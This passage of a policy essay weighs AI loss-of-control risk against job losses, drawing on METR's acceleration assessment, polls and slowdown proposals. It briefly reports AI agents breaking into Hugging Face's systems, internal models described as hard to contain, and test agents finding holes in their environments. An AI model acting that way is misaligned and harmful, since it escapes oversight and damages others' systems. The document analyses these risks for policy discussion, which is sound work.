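The case for urgency depends partly on how much AI accelerates its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this at a leading company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks working with internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

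The figure comes largely from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

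METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues concluded, which would be a dramatic change. On the estimate that overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, AI alone makes it only about 1.3 times as fast, which would be a useful productivity gain.

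People still do the most important parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This weakens the objection that experiments and scarce chips will soon stop the acceleration, but it doesn't establish that AI will improve itself without people. The benchmarks also consist of tasks with clear answers, where AI has advanced fastest.

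Even a doubled pace of AI progress leaves developers less time to correct a fault before the next generation of models arrives, unless safety work has sped up too. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, which would have helped show whether safety work had sped up. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check the main finding either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern if a race is dangerous, though withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that the redactions happened. But it acknowledges that criticising redactions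 might affect its future access to companies, so readers have to trust an evaluator that needs the cooperation of the companies it evaluates.

Anthropic's earlier disclosures show why the missing evidence matters, because a defensible public statement left out most of the company's doubt. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

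METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. This is a forecast by the people with the best data, and a fairly serious admission to make to prospective investors, but it is not evidence that humans have stopped directing the research.

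### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Most public tests cover models that companies have decided to release, so they miss the systems that matter most to the risk of a fast loss of control. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

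OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model.

These employees have seen systems that outsiders have not, and their doubts go against their employers' commercial interests. But "many" is imprecise, and worried staff have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. A model can also be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, which is a different problem from losing control of it. The claim that models were hard to contain is more relevant, but the companies have not published the details needed to judge how alarming it is. An agent that keeps finding holes in a test environment is worrying, but its developers can still turn it off.

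Anthropic's reply shows the weakness of treating non-release as a safeguard. An unreleased model can still write the company's code and help train its successor, as the fictional Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Keeping the model internal prevents misuse by customers, but also keeps it from the outside researchers most likely to notice what the company's own tests missed.

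## Competition for public attention and for policy

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, including job losses. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it. If the editors were right, mass unemployment and loss of control would compete for attention.

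*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps and doubts most of them. One step is the claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rush that followed made people worry about extinction. It concedes that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves, but questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

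### Headlines about extinction and concern about current harms

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans.

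Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential threats, current harms or benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

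These are the effects of the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing:

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

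If talk of extinction distracted people from current harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people more worried about current harms, perhaps because any alarming news about AI has that effect. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones.

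This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, but the test was mild. Participants saw five headlines once, whereas the critics object to years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower. The "immediate" harms included bias and misinformation as well as job losses, so the results don't isolate concern about jobs.

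The experiments also provide little evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that they leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and what regulators work on. A ministry with ten AI specialists would find it harder to work on both risks at once than a reader would to worry about both.

### What Americans say when pollsters ask about both

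An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, asked about jobs and control in the same words, which most polls don't do, so the answers are easier to compare. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said this about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise workers and human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

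The public does not seem to rank one risk clearly above the other. But respondents could call every goal very important without having to choose between them, so their answers give little guidance to a government that does have to choose.

The other polls are a poor basis for comparing the two risks. In an October survey by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65% feared that AI could cause significant job losses and 73% saw a high risk of it leading to the hacking of secure systems, according to KFBK News Radio's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The higher figure for hacking doesn't show that more people fear loss of control than job losses, because a criminal can use AI for hacking while keeping full control of it.

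Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people.

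Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Wording affected the results, and 37% of respondents chose a middle answer when the Pew Research Center offered one. But in all five surveys, more people had a negative view than a positive one. The negative overall mood is therefore a fairly reliable finding, but an eight-point gap between two differently worded questions may only reflect the wording.

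### Worry that leads to action

People who tell a pollster they are worried may still do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which would mobilise them. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In a related survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI itself as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

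Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, such as job loss, in the hope that public pressure will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

The plan depends on what people demand once they are angry. A driver who fears losing their job might support limits on AI development, which could help keep superintelligence under control, but might be just as satisfied with a generous redundancy payment, which would not help. The tests also date from 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Extinction may seem less abstract since then, although no repeat of the tests has shown this.

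### How public statements treat the two risks

Experts' open letters have mostly addressed the two risks separately. Stanford's digital economy lab organised the four-sentence letter "We Must Act Now", published on 13 July 2026. It singles out "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it when it was published, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

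In the same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which is about control and doesn't mention jobs. They warned that automated AI research could push AI's capabilities beyond people's "ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one.

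The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence covers both risks. Its list of concerns starts with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with extinction. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Those conditions are mainly about control. Developers could still build a safe superintelligence that had public support, even if it ended paid work, although voters who expected to lose their jobs might well withhold that support.

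In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei listed AI that acts on its own and economic disruption as separate dangers. He wanted limited rules at first, with stronger ones only if better evidence of danger appeared. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress because AI was accelerating its own development and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He still listed "serious economic disruption" among the risks, but neither of his two main reasons for slowing down was about jobs.

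A few people have signed statements about both risks. Yoshua Bengio signed the Statement on Superintelligence and the economists' letter. Amodei signed the employees' statement, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These signatures show that at least some prominent people see no contradiction in pressing for action on both risks, but signing takes almost no effort, so they don't reveal how anyone would divide a budget. The two letters of July 2026 also suggest that a campaign about one risk need not crowd out a campaign about the other.

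### Policies aimed at jobs

Most policies address one risk and do little about the other. Karger and colleagues asked their panel to estimate the effects of six policies, each on its own, including under rapid AI progress:

| Policy | Economists' forecast under rapid progress | Economists' view | Public's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Participation +1 point in 2030 | 71.8% support | – |
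| Universal basic income | Participation −2 points | 37.4% support | 47.9% support |
| Job guarantee | – | 13.7% support | 57.1% support |
| Tax on computing | – | 45.9% oppose | – |

One percentage point of labour force participation is about 2.76 million Americans. But the same economists expected rapid AI progress to lower participation from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, so retraining would offset less than a third of the fall. They gave the policy only a 10% chance of becoming law, even though most supported it. Even a good programme would achieve much less once AI learned new work as quickly as people, as in the Millennium Project's mixed scenario.

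Labor force participation is a poor measure of basic income, which is meant to provide income without work, so the estimate for that policy is less bad than it looks. The estimate does matter if people need jobs for status or, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, for political influence.

None of these policies would make an AI system easier to correct or shut down. The tax on computing might slow development a little by making training more expensive.

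### Policies aimed at control

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time would go towards better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

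Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities has a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Both descriptions can be true. Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use them when training starts. The six-week delay might lose the company its place in the race while hardly changing when the first dangerous system arrives. The estimate also measures only delay. The extra weeks and the 100 staff would be worth far more than three days if they produced a much better-aligned model, but even a six-month delay would achieve little if nothing came of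 the work.

Amodei has also proposed a "waiting period" of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. These are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty, for a rule that applied throughout the acceleration:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
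|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for. They appear to be right unless the waiting periods become much longer.

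All these numbers depend on one model of how quickly AI will improve, and the people who built it want a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. But the reasoning behind the training delay's small effect is easy to follow and does not depend on their politics.

### Where one policy could serve both aims

Lifland's second column shows that a rule designed to keep AI under control would also give workers more time. If AI able to do most office work arrived five months later, large-scale job losses would presumably start later too. Five months is very little for someone who needs two years to train as a nurse. A slowdown of several years would substantially help both that person and researchers trying to detect deception in AI systems.

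Slower AI progress could also mean more people in work but less money for the typical household, about $8,000 a year less by 2050 according to the economists' forecasts. People who highly value secure jobs might accept the lower income even if they thought there was no risk of losing control of AI.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed preventing companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, partly by capping the computing power they can use. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of those properties. Systems with all three are the most able to escape control, and also the most able to replace a whole worker instead of helping with part of the job.

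Aguirre's proposal would not stop all job losses. A narrow system that only drives lorries could put every lorry driver out of work. The rule would also be harder to introduce now than when he wrote, because companies already sell agents that have all three properties to some degree. Governments would have to decide how much autonomy was too much, and perhaps make companies withdraw products that customers rely on.

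Independent safety standards have the clearest public support. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet them "even if it slows down AI development". Such standards mainly address the risk of losing control over AI, and they would help workers only to the extent that they delayed automation.

### Where the policies conflict

The clearest conflict arises if governments pay people from the growth of AI companies. Suppose a public fund owns shares in these companies and gives every adult $4,000 a year from their profits. A safety rule that halved those profits for two years would cost each adult $4,000. Most people who now support safety standards have not had to weigh them against a loss like that. Someone who had lost their job and relied on the payment would have a strong reason to vote against the rule, and a government with a large stake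 in the companies would have a similar reason not to propose it.

Sharing the profits of AI isn't wrong just because it can give a government a financial stake in the companies it regulates. A public fund that sold its AI shares over time and bought other assets would reduce the government's dependence on those companies, though a broad slump after an AI crash could still hurt the fund. A basic income financed from general taxation would also reduce this dependence, but wouldn't end it if AI companies came to pay most of the tax.

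A tax on computing has a milder version of the same problem. It could serve both aims at first by making automation and training more expensive, but once the government needs the revenue, it also needs companies to keep using more computing power.

Some economic policies would make superintelligence harder to control. Karger and colleagues asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. Economists expected it to raise annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, the same as they expected from retraining. Retraining would bring that growth without speeding up AI, so a government worried about both risks has a good reason to prefer it.

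Work on jobs and work on control could also compete for money and staff, but they require fairly different expertise. Few people who run retraining schemes could test whether an AI system is hiding something. When Anthropic put more people on alignment, it took them from teams that make AI more capable, not from its research on employment. At AI companies, work on control may compete much more with efforts to speed up AI progress than with work on jobs.

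### The case against slowing down

Slower AI development would also cause deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Similar deaths caused by delay would be easy to overlook because nobody would know whom a faster cure would have saved.

A made-up example shows how this weighs against the risk of extinction. Suppose AI would eventually save 15 million lives a year, and a one-year slowdown postponed this by a year. An additional 15 million people would die because of the slowdown. With 8 billion people alive, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. Someone who puts that chance at 5% would need the extra year to bring it down to 4.8%, which seems achievable. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should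 oppose the slowdown, because even removing the risk entirely would save only 8 million lives on average.

The calculation leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for caution, and assumes that people use the year well. Amodei says early proposals for a pause made little sense because the AI of 2023 was too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from it. He thinks current models provide plenty to study. He also rejects a complete halt, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

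The other main objection is that rivals would not slow down. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week pause across the whole American industry would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If a less careful rival then took the lead, the slowdown could make loss of control more likely.

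Most Americans seem willing to risk their country's lead in AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% thought developing AI safely was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% preferred keeping the lead, according to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In the same poll, 55% thought slowing AI would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. These answers are evidence of what voters would accept, but not of how China would respond.

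Lifland agrees that America's lead is too short for it to slow down alone for long, but his conclusion is the opposite of Trump's. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that his group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

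An agreement would then depend on whether each side could check that the other was complying. Amodei also hopes for global coordination but expects verification to be difficult. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre more easily than they could tell what its owners were training. A country that suspected cheating would be under pressure to cheat too.

Rival countries are less of an obstacle to policies for workers than to policies against loss of control. A country can retrain people or pay a basic income whatever China does, although high taxes might drive some companies abroad. Governments therefore have little excuse to wait for a treaty on AI before helping workers, even if they think loss of control is the greater danger.
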